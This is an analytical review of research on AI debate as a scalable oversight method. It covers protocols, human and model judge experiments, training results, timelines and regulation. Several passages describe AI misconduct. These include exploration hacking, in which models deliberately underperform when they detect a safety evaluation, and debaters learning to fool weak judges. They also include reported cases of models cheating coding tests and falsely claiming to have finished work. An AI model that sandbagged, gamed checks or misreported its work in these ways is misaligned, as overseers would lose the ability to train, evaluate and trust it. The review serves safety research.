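Discussion then moved the judges towards the majority view. Requiring a consensus reduced the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those models also had different invented backgrounds, so the experiment cannot show which kind of variety helped.

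This fits Voudouris's warning about shared errors. A developer who wants jurors with uncorrelated errors has much the same problem as a judge who wants independent evidence, because people who seem different may share the relevant misconception.

### Models standing in for people

The theorems take human answers from the oracle. In training, a model would have to supply most of those answers, so its errors would matter as well as the humans' errors.

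Results with such judges vary widely between models. In Carro and colleagues' tests without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose with debate from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is worse than guessing. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, which left little for debate to add.

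Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate beats consultancy on code, logic and mathematics once the judge is capable enough. They also point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that consultancy can be an artificially weak baseline if the adviser has to defend an answer it would not endorse, which may account for some of debate's apparent advantage in earlier work.

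In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the debaters had fixed positions and weren't trained against the judges, so the results describe typical arguments rather than the worst ones a debater could find. Even a crude search can begin to find those. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a debater wrote several versions of an argument and kept the best. With ten versions, accuracy improved by 20–40%, but sometimes debaters had already begun to exploit the judge's mistakes.

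## Whether training would produce honest play

Keeping the best of ten arguments is mild optimisation. Training would run many thousands of debates and adjust the model after each batch, so it would find more of the judge's weaknesses, but it might also find good honest play. The theorems don't settle whether it would, because they show which strategies would win but not which ones a network will learn.

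### Equilibria and where training stops

Suppose Alice has two ways of playing against Bob, whose strategy never changes. She can bluff, which wins 50% of the time, or argue honestly, which takes practice and wins 30% of the time for a beginner but 90% for an expert. Let p be the share of debates in which she argues honestly, and let her win rate in those debates be 30% + 60% × p. Training makes her use the strategy with the higher win rate more often.

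Whether Alice learns to argue honestly depends on how often she does so at the start, and the tipping point is one third of the time. If she starts out honest 40% of the time, her honest arguments win 54% of the time, which beats bluffing. Training then makes her honest more often, the practice improves her honest arguments, and she ends up always honest, with a win rate of 90%. If she starts out honest 20% of the time, her honest arguments win only 42% of the time. Training makes them rarer, so she gets less practice, and she ends up always bluffing, with a win rate of 50%.

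A theorem about this game would correctly show that expert honesty is Alice's best strategy, but it would not show where p starts. A developer watching the reward would see it level off in both cases, and no small change to her strategy would help the Alice who always bluffs.

Irving described two kinds of failure to 80,000 Hours. In the first, a training method has no good end point, so enough training always leads to a bad result. In the second, a good end point exists, but the model never reaches it because it started too far away. Proofs about the rules of debate can help exclude the first kind of failure, but they provide little information about the second.

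### Learning to play very large games

Game theorists partly understand how players reach an equilibrium through repeated play. They measure regret, the extra reward a player would have earned by playing the single best move in every round. If both players in a zero-sum game keep their average regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium. The usual algorithms consider every possible move, which is infeasible when a move can be any paragraph of English.

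To get round this, Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), gave each player an oracle that finds the best reply to all the opponent's moves so far. With N possible moves, an efficient algorithm that uses this oracle can still have regret of around √N. But if the oracle adds random noise to the rewards before it chooses, total regret over T rounds grows only as √(T log N). For 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible moves, ignoring constant factors, average regret would fall to a tenth of the maximum reward after about 70,000 rounds.

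The result relies mainly on an oracle that can find the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ replies. Training is supposed to teach a debater to do this, but nobody can guarantee that it will. The result also concerns average play over all the rounds, whereas a developer would normally deploy the latest model. In rock-paper-scissors, two players can cycle through the moves forever and have perfectly balanced averages, although both are predictable in every round.

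### Learning from verdicts alone

Chen and colleagues assumed that the equilibrium answer is correct. In November 2026, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues asked in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* whether debaters could learn the correct answers from the judge's verdicts alone. They think that an AI system's advantage over people will come less from computing power than from facts it has learned about the world, and that a theory of debate should therefore be about learning.

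In each round of the model, Alice proposes a yes or no answer to a question. The debaters exchange a fixed number of arguments and see the verdict, but nobody tells them the true answer. They start with a list of possible judges that includes the real one. For each judge on the list, the correct answer to a question is the one Alice could defend against any reply. The theory counts the rounds in which Alice proposes a wrong answer.

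In one small example, the same question comes up in every round, and Alice has two arguments, one strong and one weak. The judge gives the correct answer if she uses the strong one, whatever Bob says, but repeats Bob's answer if she uses the weak one. Alice doesn't know the correct answer or which argument is strong, so she picks one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random, keeps it as long as she wins, and tries another when she loses.

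If Bob always contradicts her, every combination loses except the correct answer with the strong argument, and she loses an average of 1.5 rounds before finding it. If Bob always agrees with her, she has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case she wins every round and never corrects her answer.

Bob might agree with Alice because of how the theory defines his goal. If he tries to minimise his losses in the worst case, he has no reason to prefer contradicting her, because in that case Alice has the correct answer and the strong argument, and he loses every round whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses he could have avoided, known as his regret. With this goal, Bob always contradicts her. They also prove that the number of mistakes Alice makes is never greater than the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

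Ordinary training would probably avoid this trap, because it rewards Bob for the debates he actually wins, and he can win by contradicting Alice when she is wrong. The example is more useful as a warning about weak critics. Alice has no reason to give up a false answer that nobody challenges, and a developer who saw only her win rate would think she had learned to debate well.

Lechner and colleagues also construct a case in which competing debaters can be wrong half the time, even with the better goal, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They work out the exact number of mistakes that the best strategy can be forced to make when cooperating debaters don't randomise, and call this number the debate learning dimension, or d. They suggest that developers look into training debaters to cooperate.

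That suggestion is hard to apply to the problem debate is meant to solve. The cooperating debaters share the aim of making few mistakes, but nobody in the model observes the mistakes. A real training process could reward the debaters only for verdicts, and two debaters that both benefit from a favourable verdict might cooperate to mislead the judge.

Their result about unreliable judges is more worrying. A learner who sees the correct answers, except for k wrong ones, can limit its mistakes to about k plus some smaller terms. But when debaters see only verdicts, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to kd. Ignoring the constant factor, a judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds could make the debaters wrong in 10% of them when d is 10. No strategy can do much better in the worst case, although a randomised one keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16kd.

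The debaters in the model can search every possible history of the game with unlimited computing power, and they know from the start which judges are possible. The results therefore identify some obstacles that better training methods can't remove. But the model doesn't include a neural network, so the results don't predict how often a trained network would run into these obstacles.

### Models that hold back during training

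Alice misses honest play by accident in all these examples, but a model might also avoid it on purpose. In the example with two strategies, a model with a hidden reason to keep bluffing could argue honestly in fewer than a third of its debates, and training would then make honest play even rarer.

This is called exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues explain in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that it is possible because the model produces its own training data. In a common method, the model attempts the same task several times and training strengthens the better attempts. If the model never makes a better attempt, training has nothing to strengthen.

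A model that is holding back undermines an asymptotic guarantee because it also generates any extra training data, so more training may not help. The reward levels off, just as it would at an equilibrium.

UK AISI's 2025 agenda lists several ways to look for exploration hacking. One is to freeze one debater and keep training the other, Bob, against it. If the two had reached an equilibrium, the extra training should barely raise Bob's win rate. If his win rate rises from 50% to 70%, the earlier training had missed a better strategy. The test could fail if Bob continues to hold back during the extra training.

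Developers could also estimate how much reward more exploration should bring, either by taking many answers from a trusted model, keeping the best, and measuring the improvement, or by training a separate model to predict it. A debater whose reward grew much less than predicted would look suspicious. However, the most trusted models are likely to be weaker, and may not find the strategies that a superhuman debater is avoiding.

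The agenda also asked researchers to build models that hold back deliberately, and Jang and colleagues have done this. One of their models passed about 65% of the tests on ordinary coding problems, but only about 20% when the problem contained a sign that it came from a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning recovered the hidden ability in a version they had trained lightly to underperform, but not in one they had trained more heavily.

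Other countermeasures did better. A second model that was given only the code and a short explanation could distinguish deliberate failure from lack of ability. Adding a little random noise to the network's weights temporarily improved its performance on the suppressed tasks, which suggested that the ability was still there. About 100 steps of training on good solutions from a smaller model restored the performance fully. This training requires solutions that are known to be good, which may not exist for superhuman research.

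Jang and colleagues also found that it is harder for a model to hold back when scores are graded than when they are all-or-nothing, because with graded scores slightly different attempts earn different rewards. This counts in favour of protocols that set rewards in proportion to the size of an error, as prover-estimator debate does.

Existing models seem able to think of exploration hacking but not to do it reliably. In simulated tests, Jang and colleagues let 12 models find files containing information about their own training. A judging model classed about a fifth of the responses as exploration hacking. A model would have to do this much more consistently to defeat real training. The tested models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which are no longer the most capable, and none of the experiments involved debate.

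### Whether dominant strategies are easier to learn

Theorists can try to make honest play easier to learn by choosing better rules. Li and colleagues expect their October 2026 protocol to do this, because honesty is a dominant strategy in it.

That seems plausible, because in prover-estimator debate Bob has to catch up whenever Alice changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns only from debates in which he plays close to his best. In the October protocol, a fixed program can play Bob, so only Alice needs training.

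But Bob never changed in the two-strategy example either, and Alice could still end up bluffing. Honesty is dominant only if Alice carries it out properly, which she won't do early in training. With three rounds and a fractional block sensitivity of 4, she may lose only one debate in 64 when she lies. Suppose she also breaks a rule in 5% of her honest debates, because stable arguments for true answers are hard to find, and in 1% of her dishonest ones, because she can invent convenient evidence. She then loses 5% of the time when honest and about 2.5% when lying, so training will favour lying until her honest arguments improve.

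Developers could probably reduce this problem by starting with one-round debates, in which a liar loses at least a quarter of the time. They could also show the model examples of good honest arguments first. Researchers would need to run experiments to find out whether either would work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that their theorem for prover-estimator debate also provides a check on training. A good Bob holds a dishonest Alice's average payoff below a known threshold, so a developer could tell from her payoff whether training had succeeded. The check is unreliable if Bob is careless, because a dishonest Alice can then score well too.

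### Attempts to train debaters

Guan and Hou's unsuccessful test of prover-estimator debate was also the first published attempt to train models with it. They started with two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, which is very small by current standards. They followed the theorists' advice about timing, updating the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or produced uninformative debates.

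Guan and Hou conclude that training does not reliably produce the behaviour that is incentivised at equilibrium, and that small scale does not fully explain this. Their experiment can't really establish the second point. Training ran for at most 100 iterations, so the prover received about 20 updates. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims rather than to win the game the theorem describes. The failure shows that the protocol doesn't work automatically, as few people would have expected it to, but it is weak evidence about what a capable model would learn.

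Google DeepMind tried a simpler debate with much stronger models, in work involving Jonah Brown-Cohen and Rohin Shah. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model judges whether her final answer is right. The same network plays both debaters. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers had the true answers and could use them to measure what was happening, but never used them in training.

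Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Keeping accuracy steady matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. When the team weakened the judge further, it became easier to fool, but letting Alice reply to Bob's criticism made up for this.

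The good result depended on a rule that did not come from any theorem. In early runs Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The team fixed this by limiting Bob to 150 words, although a short limit can also prevent a useful explanation. They think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge by default. Carro and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

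Training models to be easy to check can also make them less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) discusses a related game in which a model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can verify. This model is less accurate than one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee propose training one model to find the solution and a second to rewrite it in a form that is easier to check.

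All these results come from short games. Google DeepMind's debates had at most three turns, and Irving says that today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns. The recursive protocols need honest play in every round, because one bad answer deep in the argument can lose Alice a debate she should have won. Nobody has yet shown that a trained model can play honestly through every round. Longer debates may become practical as models improve, but those models will also be better at finding a judge's weaknesses.

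### Critics in large-scale training

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek was already using a method much like debate as part of training a leading mathematical model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Rewarding correct final answers wasn't enough, because a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning and many theorems have no numerical answer to check.

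Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer it came to their scores. It could therefore be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if it listed faults that weren't there. So they trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. After the verifier was trained with this feedback, the average quality of its criticism, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before.

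The verifier then supplied the reward for the model that wrote the proofs. That model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for reporting a mistake than for leaving it out. As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the team had the verifier examine each proof many times and the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

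Li and colleagues describe DeepSeek's method as debate-like training. It does resemble debate, but the critics weren't playing a zero-sum game. They were rewarded for agreeing with experts, or with labels that the team had checked against expert judgement. There is no theorem showing that honest criticism is the best strategy in this setup. The newest debate protocols also handle proofs badly, because every step of a proof has to hold. DeepSeek's method could still work because competition proofs are short enough for a critic to read in full, and a fault missed in one reading may be found in another. On the hardest problems, the model kept revising until a proof had passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of attempts.

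DeepSeek found a useful arrangement by trial and error, and Google DeepMind found its word limit the same way. Both teams got practical benefits from critics without first proving that training would reach an equilibrium, which is a problem for anyone who hoped that theorems would decide which kinds of debate developers adopt. The theorists wanted support for a safety case, which an impressive competition score doesn't provide, and they never claimed that a proof was necessary for better mathematics.

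The case for theory now depends more on work that experts can't check. DeepSeek could train the meta-verifier because mathematicians could read the criticisms and identify the imaginary faults. Google DeepMind had the true answers, so it could see that the judge was failing. Developers without such experts or answers would need another way to find loopholes like these before models learned to exploit them in training. A proof about the rules of the game could rule out some of them.

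## Whether the theory can arrive in time and be used

A proof about debate can help only if theorists find it before developers train the systems it concerns, and the developers then use it. The theory has taken eight years to reach its present state, and Irving thinks superintelligence is most likely two or three years away. Even if the theory were finished, a company would have to choose to accept the extra cost of a protocol it could do without, unless someone with authority over it demanded the evidence.

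### Two years or ten

Irving gave this forecast to 80,000 Hours in mid-2026, which makes 2028 or 2029 the most likely date. The timing depends mainly on how fast AI improves at work that takes judgement, since models already do well where a program can check the answer. He expects companies to improve models at such work by collecting more and better training data. Tom Reed, the interviewer, objected that data on long, loosely defined work such as running a company would accumulate slowly, which to him suggested ten years. Irving replied that models are getting good at making training data by turning existing records into tasks for training other models. He accepted that it could take ten years, and said he hoped the people who expect ten or twenty are right.

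Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, is at least as worried about the near future. In lectures in November 2026, he said there was a high risk that AI systems would take control from people within three years, and a material risk within six to twelve months. Neither man has given up on theory, though. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

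The dates of the main protocols give a rough idea of how many more theorists could produce in the time available. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published doubly-efficient debate in November 2023, five and a half years after the original proposal. Prover-estimator debate followed 19 months later, and Li and colleagues' improvement on it came 16 months after that. At about a year and a half per protocol, theorists would produce one or two more by Irving's dates and about seven in ten years.

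One or two more protocols would probably not complete a safety case. The lower bound of October 2026 means that the next large advance needs a new assumption about human judgement, which researchers would then have to test on people. The safety case also needs results on training and on consistent human error, where the theory is less advanced. Ten years would leave time for several failed attempts. If the short forecast is right, developers could realistically learn from the work which oversight methods to avoid and find some reasons to prefer one design over another.

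The past pace may be a poor guide to future progress because so few people worked on these results. But people have to choose a strategy before they know which forecast is right. Irving expects people to still be arguing about timelines a week before somebody trains a superintelligence.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Irving hopes to gain time by automating research. People can only get useful research from AI models if they can tell good work from bad. Judging an experiment takes expertise, but a computer can check a proof written in Lean. Theorists could have models attempt thousands of conjectures, automatically discard the failed proofs and spend their own time on the rest. Resolution, Irving's new organisation, considers a proof "worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research is promising.

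Researchers have already checked one debate theorem in Lean. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a proof of the main 2023 result, in the version where human answers are random. Irving (2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, but the work provided basic definitions that others could use to formalise later results.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 make the plan far more plausible than it was when the institute published its agenda in May 2025. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once, takes exponential time. Lean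 verified the proof, and Anthropic posted its own refutation.

The October result is closer to debate because both belong to computational complexity. Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis, and their conclusions are now unsupported. Li and colleagues' lower bound is on the number of questions put to a black box, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not affect it.

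Debate theorists have reported little use of these abilities so far. Lechner and colleagues, who studied whether debaters can learn from verdicts alone, used ChatGPT and Claude to brainstorm some proof ideas and examples, but wrote and verified every proof themselves. Theirs appears to be the only published work on debate theorems that discloses help from AI. The acknowledgements in Li and colleagues' paper and in *How to Avoid Debate* don't mention any, although researchers don't always report such help.

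Faster proving also shortens only the time researchers spend on proofs. If proofs took up half of the eight years since 2018, theorists would still have needed four years even if models had done all the proving instantly. To fit the same research into two and a half years, models would have had to do about 70% of all the work instantly.

### Choosing what to prove

Resolution's founders acknowledge that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a faulty definition of stability in June 2025 and a corrected one 13 months later. Trying to formalise the proof in Lean would probably have exposed the error sooner, but Lean could not have supplied a better definition.

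Once someone had connected stability with fractional block sensitivity, the rest was fairly easy, and the proof that the October protocol catches a liar takes about a page. Irving hopes for more cases like this. He thinks the work could take decades if alignment needs deep new theory. If it mainly needs a good mathematical description of reasoners that combine limited computing power with learned rules of thumb, he thinks theorists might make real progress in six months or a year. Models trained on the whole literature may be good at noticing connections like the one with fractional block sensitivity.

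A LessWrong user, lunatic at large, pointed out that before AI models can produce verified alignment proofs, someone has to state the problems in a form that a proof checker such as Lean accepts. When this user looked, Lean's main mathematical library contained almost no game theory, which debate depends on.

Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, make a broader case against relying on automated alignment research. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. They focus on fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in real use, or choosing which research to pursue. A model trained on such judgements will make errors that reviewers tend to miss.

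In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but the idea was abandoned after experiments and the theory of relativity. Alignment researchers may not get a second chance if their error leads a company to deploy a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues also cite bad behaviour that is still easy to catch. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as the work becomes harder to check.

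Theory is less exposed to this danger than experimental work, because the checker rejects a false proof no matter who wrote it. But people still have to judge whether a correct theorem is useful. A model could prove many theorems about debates in which human judgement has some convenient structure, and they would be useless for safety if people's judgements lack that structure. A model that has learned to please reviewers would also tend to propose assumptions that reviewers find plausible, whether or not they are true. Debate might eventually help people supervise this work, but theorists would then be relying on automated research to finish the tool they need to check that research.

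Irving and Jacob Pfau published this critique a month before they announced Resolution, an organisation that invests heavily in automation. The two positions are compatible because Resolution's founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time. They plan to test AI-assisted theory with experiments as well as proofs, and they expect people to work alongside the models, much as programmers use coding agents. Working this way is slower than the method behind the Erdős result, in which a model worked by itself through a large set of well-defined problems.

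### What debate would cost a company

Li and colleagues describe their protocol as a trade-off in which allowing more fragile arguments requires more computation to check them. The table shows how the total computation used to train a model would change if a company ran enough debates on each answer to catch a false one 99% of the time. It assumes that grading takes up 1% of that total, that one debate takes as much computation as grading one answer in the usual way, and that every step of an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of 4.

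| Rounds in each debate | Debates per answer | Total training cost, compared with ordinary grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 72 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 293 | 3.9 times |
| 6 | About 19,000 | About 190 times |

The real figures could be lower, because training can work with a less reliable verdict on each answer, or higher, because a debate involves much more writing than a grade. Either way, the number of rounds matters most. Irving thinks that during a temporary pause companies might be able to use an alignment method that is two to ten times slower, but that this would be hard in the middle of a race. On these assumptions, three rounds would fall within his range and six would be far outside it.

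Companies will pay for a method that makes their models more capable, which is why critics resembling debaters already help to train mathematical models. Companies would be harder to persuade to adopt debate if it made a model safer but not noticeably more capable. Irving expects them to choose among oversight methods by trying them and keeping whatever works. A protocol whose advantage appears only once models surpass human ability would do badly in such trials.

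Theorists might also influence companies without persuading them to adopt a whole protocol. Irving would like Resolution to use a proof and a small experiment to show companies that one method fails at a particular obstacle and another does not, then let them adapt the better method to their own systems. This would take far fewer resources, but the company would have no guarantee to cite in a safety case.

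According to Resolution's founders, no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build AI at the largest scale. Irving says the companies used to be rather dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but still aren't doing it. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because it works on both debate theorems and debate training.

### Who could demand a safety case

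A company would have a stronger reason to pay if a regulator required a safety case. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers wrote the debate sketch, cannot require one. It has no legal power even to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

That goodwill proved unreliable in the autumn of 2026. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In September Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to rely less on testing models before release, but they advise it against becoming a research funder,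 a role it had already taken on with the Alignment Project.

Sharing a finished model for testing takes much less work than preparing a debate safety case, and a company that can refuse to share a model can also refuse to prepare a safety case. A company could require debate safety cases in its own safety framework, but it could also remove that requirement when meeting it became burdensome.

Parliament could give the institute or another body the power to impose requirements on AI companies. Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) reports that the government had not introduced a bill more than a year after taking office. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent rather than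 requiring it, and he offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Burnham also wants the G20 countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. The institute had told him in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A standard requiring developers to supply such evidence would in effect require a safety case.

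The timing is tight, however, because Burnham hopes for an agreement at a summit in November 2027, only about seven months before the earliest date in Irving's forecast. Countries would then have to implement it. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, may not take part. Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

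Even if a company were required to make a safety case, it would not have to use debate. It could rely on tests, monitoring or limits to what the system can do, and reviewers would have to decide whether that was enough. Debate theory would matter most if the reviewers asked why the evidence should still hold for work that nobody can check.

### If development slowed down

Irving thinks developers should slow down now, and Christiano thinks they probably should. Irving describes two ways to do it: companies could pause for a few months when they are close to training a very dangerous model and move staff and computing power to safety work, or several countries could agree by treaty to a longer slowdown. He thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and a few national leaders, could be enough to bring about a slowdown, although progress would continue.

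A short pause would do more to help developers use theory than to help theorists discover it. A six-month pause would last about a third of the recent interval between protocols, but it might be long enough for a company to switch to a slower training method if theorists had already worked it out. This is an argument for working on theory before anyone has agreed to a pause.

A slowdown of several years would increase the value of the bet much more. Automation normally speeds up work on AI's abilities as well as its safety, but if companies stopped training stronger models, theorists could keep using the existing ones, which can already prove difficult theorems. Experimenters would also have time to run long debates between people and to find out how often true answers have stable arguments.

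Theorists might also help bring about a slowdown. Resolution's founders intend to publish both the obstacles and the solutions they find, and they stayed independent of the AI companies partly so that they could be vocal about the obstacles. A proof that every practical form of oversight fails beyond some level of AI ability would be a strong reason to stop below that level. The October lower bound is a much weaker result, because it depends on the black-box assumption.

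## Results that would show the bet succeeding or failing

In May 2025, UK AISI listed 14 open problems that its work on debate had raised, seven for experimenters and seven for theorists. By December 2026, researchers had solved two and made some progress on six others. I know of no published result on the remaining six, which the table marks as apparently open.

| Problem | State in December 2026 | Work that moved it |
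|---|---|---|
| **For experimenters** | | |
| Find out whether debate works with people or current models | Partly solved | Carro and colleagues with people; *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* with models; Guan and Hou's small trial of prover-estimator debate |
| Build models that practise exploration hacking, and try countermeasures | Solved | Jang and colleagues |
| Measure exploration hacking | Partly solved | Jang and colleagues |
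| Test methods for unexploitable search | Apparently open | |
| Find out whether unstable arguments are a problem in practice | Apparently open | |
| Find out whether obfuscated arguments arise in AI debates | Apparently open | |
| Design and test ways for people to judge subclaims | Partly solved | Carro and colleagues on juries; Liu and colleagues on manipulation |
| **For theorists** | | |
| Settle details of prover-estimator debate, such as how accurately Alice must estimate probabilities | Solved for that example | Li and colleagues, whose protocol doesn't use the probabilities |
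| Prove that unstable arguments can be made stable | Partly solved | Brown-Cohen and colleagues' voting theorem, which their 2026 correction made less useful |
| Show that ruling out deliberate mistakes takes less stability than ruling out all mistakes | Apparently open | |
| Define honesty formally | Apparently open | |
| Define unexploitable search formally | Partly solved | The institute's 2025 game; Holland and colleagues on a related problem |
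| Design debates that survive systematic human error | Partly solved | Irving's 2025 proposal; Zhang and colleagues for a single AI |
| Use learning theory to find situations in which a model would misbehave | Apparently open | |

UK AISI also pointed to two conjectures from the Alignment Research Center. One is about whether very unlikely patterns in a circuit must have a short explanation, and the other about whether some kinds of program are easier to defend against hidden triggers than to learn. I know of no proof or disproof of either.

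The problem of deliberate mistakes has become less urgent. Most arguments contain at least one step that everything else depends on. For example, a debater usually restates the question more exactly before offering evidence, and a wrong restatement undermines all the evidence that follows. UK AISI hoped to show that such steps are tolerable if a debater makes only accidental mistakes, because accidents rarely happen where they do the most harm. Under the October 2026 measure of fragility, one such step is tolerable even without that assumption. Adding one to the vote in which 66 of 99 papers support Alice raises ρ from 3.9 to 4.9, which roughly doubles the number of debates needed in a three-level argument.

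The lack of data from the two experiments on unstable and obfuscated arguments is most disappointing, because Elizabeth Barnes and the theorists both wanted it. Theorists have since published two more rounds of protocols without that data.

### Six milestones

The next table orders results by how directly they would support a decision to use an AI system, starting with the least direct. The goals come from the people named in the last column. I chose the fail conditions and all the numbers except the 90% target.

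| Milestone | Pass | Fail | Who proposed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protocol that uses structure in human judgement | It needs far fewer human judgements than the October lower bound, and tests on people confirm the structure | Theorists extend the bound to every kind of structure that people's judgements turn out to have | Li and colleagues |
| A theorem that tolerates biased judges | Honest answers win even though debaters can seek out questions that judges get wrong | A proof that no rules can achieve this, even when such questions are rare | UK AISI |
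| A measured share of real questions with stable arguments | At least half, in a field where developers would use debate | Fewer than one in ten | UK AISI |
| Debates between people, against skilled liars | The honest side wins more than 90% of the time, and later more than 99% | Liars have a trick that keeps working after several changes to the rules | Barnes and Christiano |
| A debate-trained model that stays honest where its judges cannot check | Its true accuracy holds up as its reward rises, and training removes bad goals that testers planted | Accuracy falls as reward rises under every set of rules tried | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*; UK AISI for the planted goals |
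| A developer's safety case that relies on debate | Outside reviewers accept it, and would have rejected it without the debate evidence | Reviewers reject the debate argument, or find that it makes no difference | Buhl and colleagues |

### What theorists can reach alone

Theorists could prove the first two results without training a model, although someone would then have to test their assumptions on people.

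Structure in human judgement could greatly reduce the number of human judgements a debate needs. Suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, so that one mistake would reverse the verdict. If human judgement is a black box, Bob and the judge need at least 45 human judgements to be right 95% of the time. But if the papers use only five statistical methods between them, and people accept or reject a paper purely because of its method, five judgements would settle the vote. For a three-level argument of the same kind, the number falls from at least 112,500 to 125.

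People would have to follow this pattern without exception. If they rejected one of the 50 papers for some other reason, the true verdict would change, and the five judgements would not show it. When 66 papers support Alice, 16 exceptions would not change the verdict, but the October protocol already handles that case efficiently. Structure therefore helps most with fragile arguments, where a slightly wrong assumption about people matters most. I expect allowing for exceptions to be the hardest part of the milestone, and a theorem that assumed a perfect pattern would not meet it.

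A theorem about biased judges has to account for a debater who searches for their mistakes. If people misjudge a random 1% of claims, a debater who can choose among 300 claims has about a 95% chance of having at least one that people get wrong, and training rewards the debater for finding it. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors consider it crucial to know how judges perform on any claim an adversary could reach.

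A debate theorem could assume limits on human error, as Zhang and colleagues do for a single AI, but it would count as a success for the bet only if developers could estimate those limits while a debater was trying to break them. Lechner and colleagues' result on unreliable judges is already some evidence against the bet.

### What needs people and ordinary models

The next two milestones require money, patient participants and publicly available models. Resolution plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs, so it could reach both milestones.

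To measure how common stable arguments are, researchers could take 200 questions with known answers from a field such as AI safety research. A strong model would build the most stable three-level argument it could for each true answer, and experts would check a sample of the subclaims and the rules for combining them. I would count an argument as stable if ρ is at most 4 at every level, since about 300 debates would then suffice to catch a liar. With 200 questions, the measured share of answers with stable arguments would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. If that share were below one half, debate would usually fail to produce an answer.

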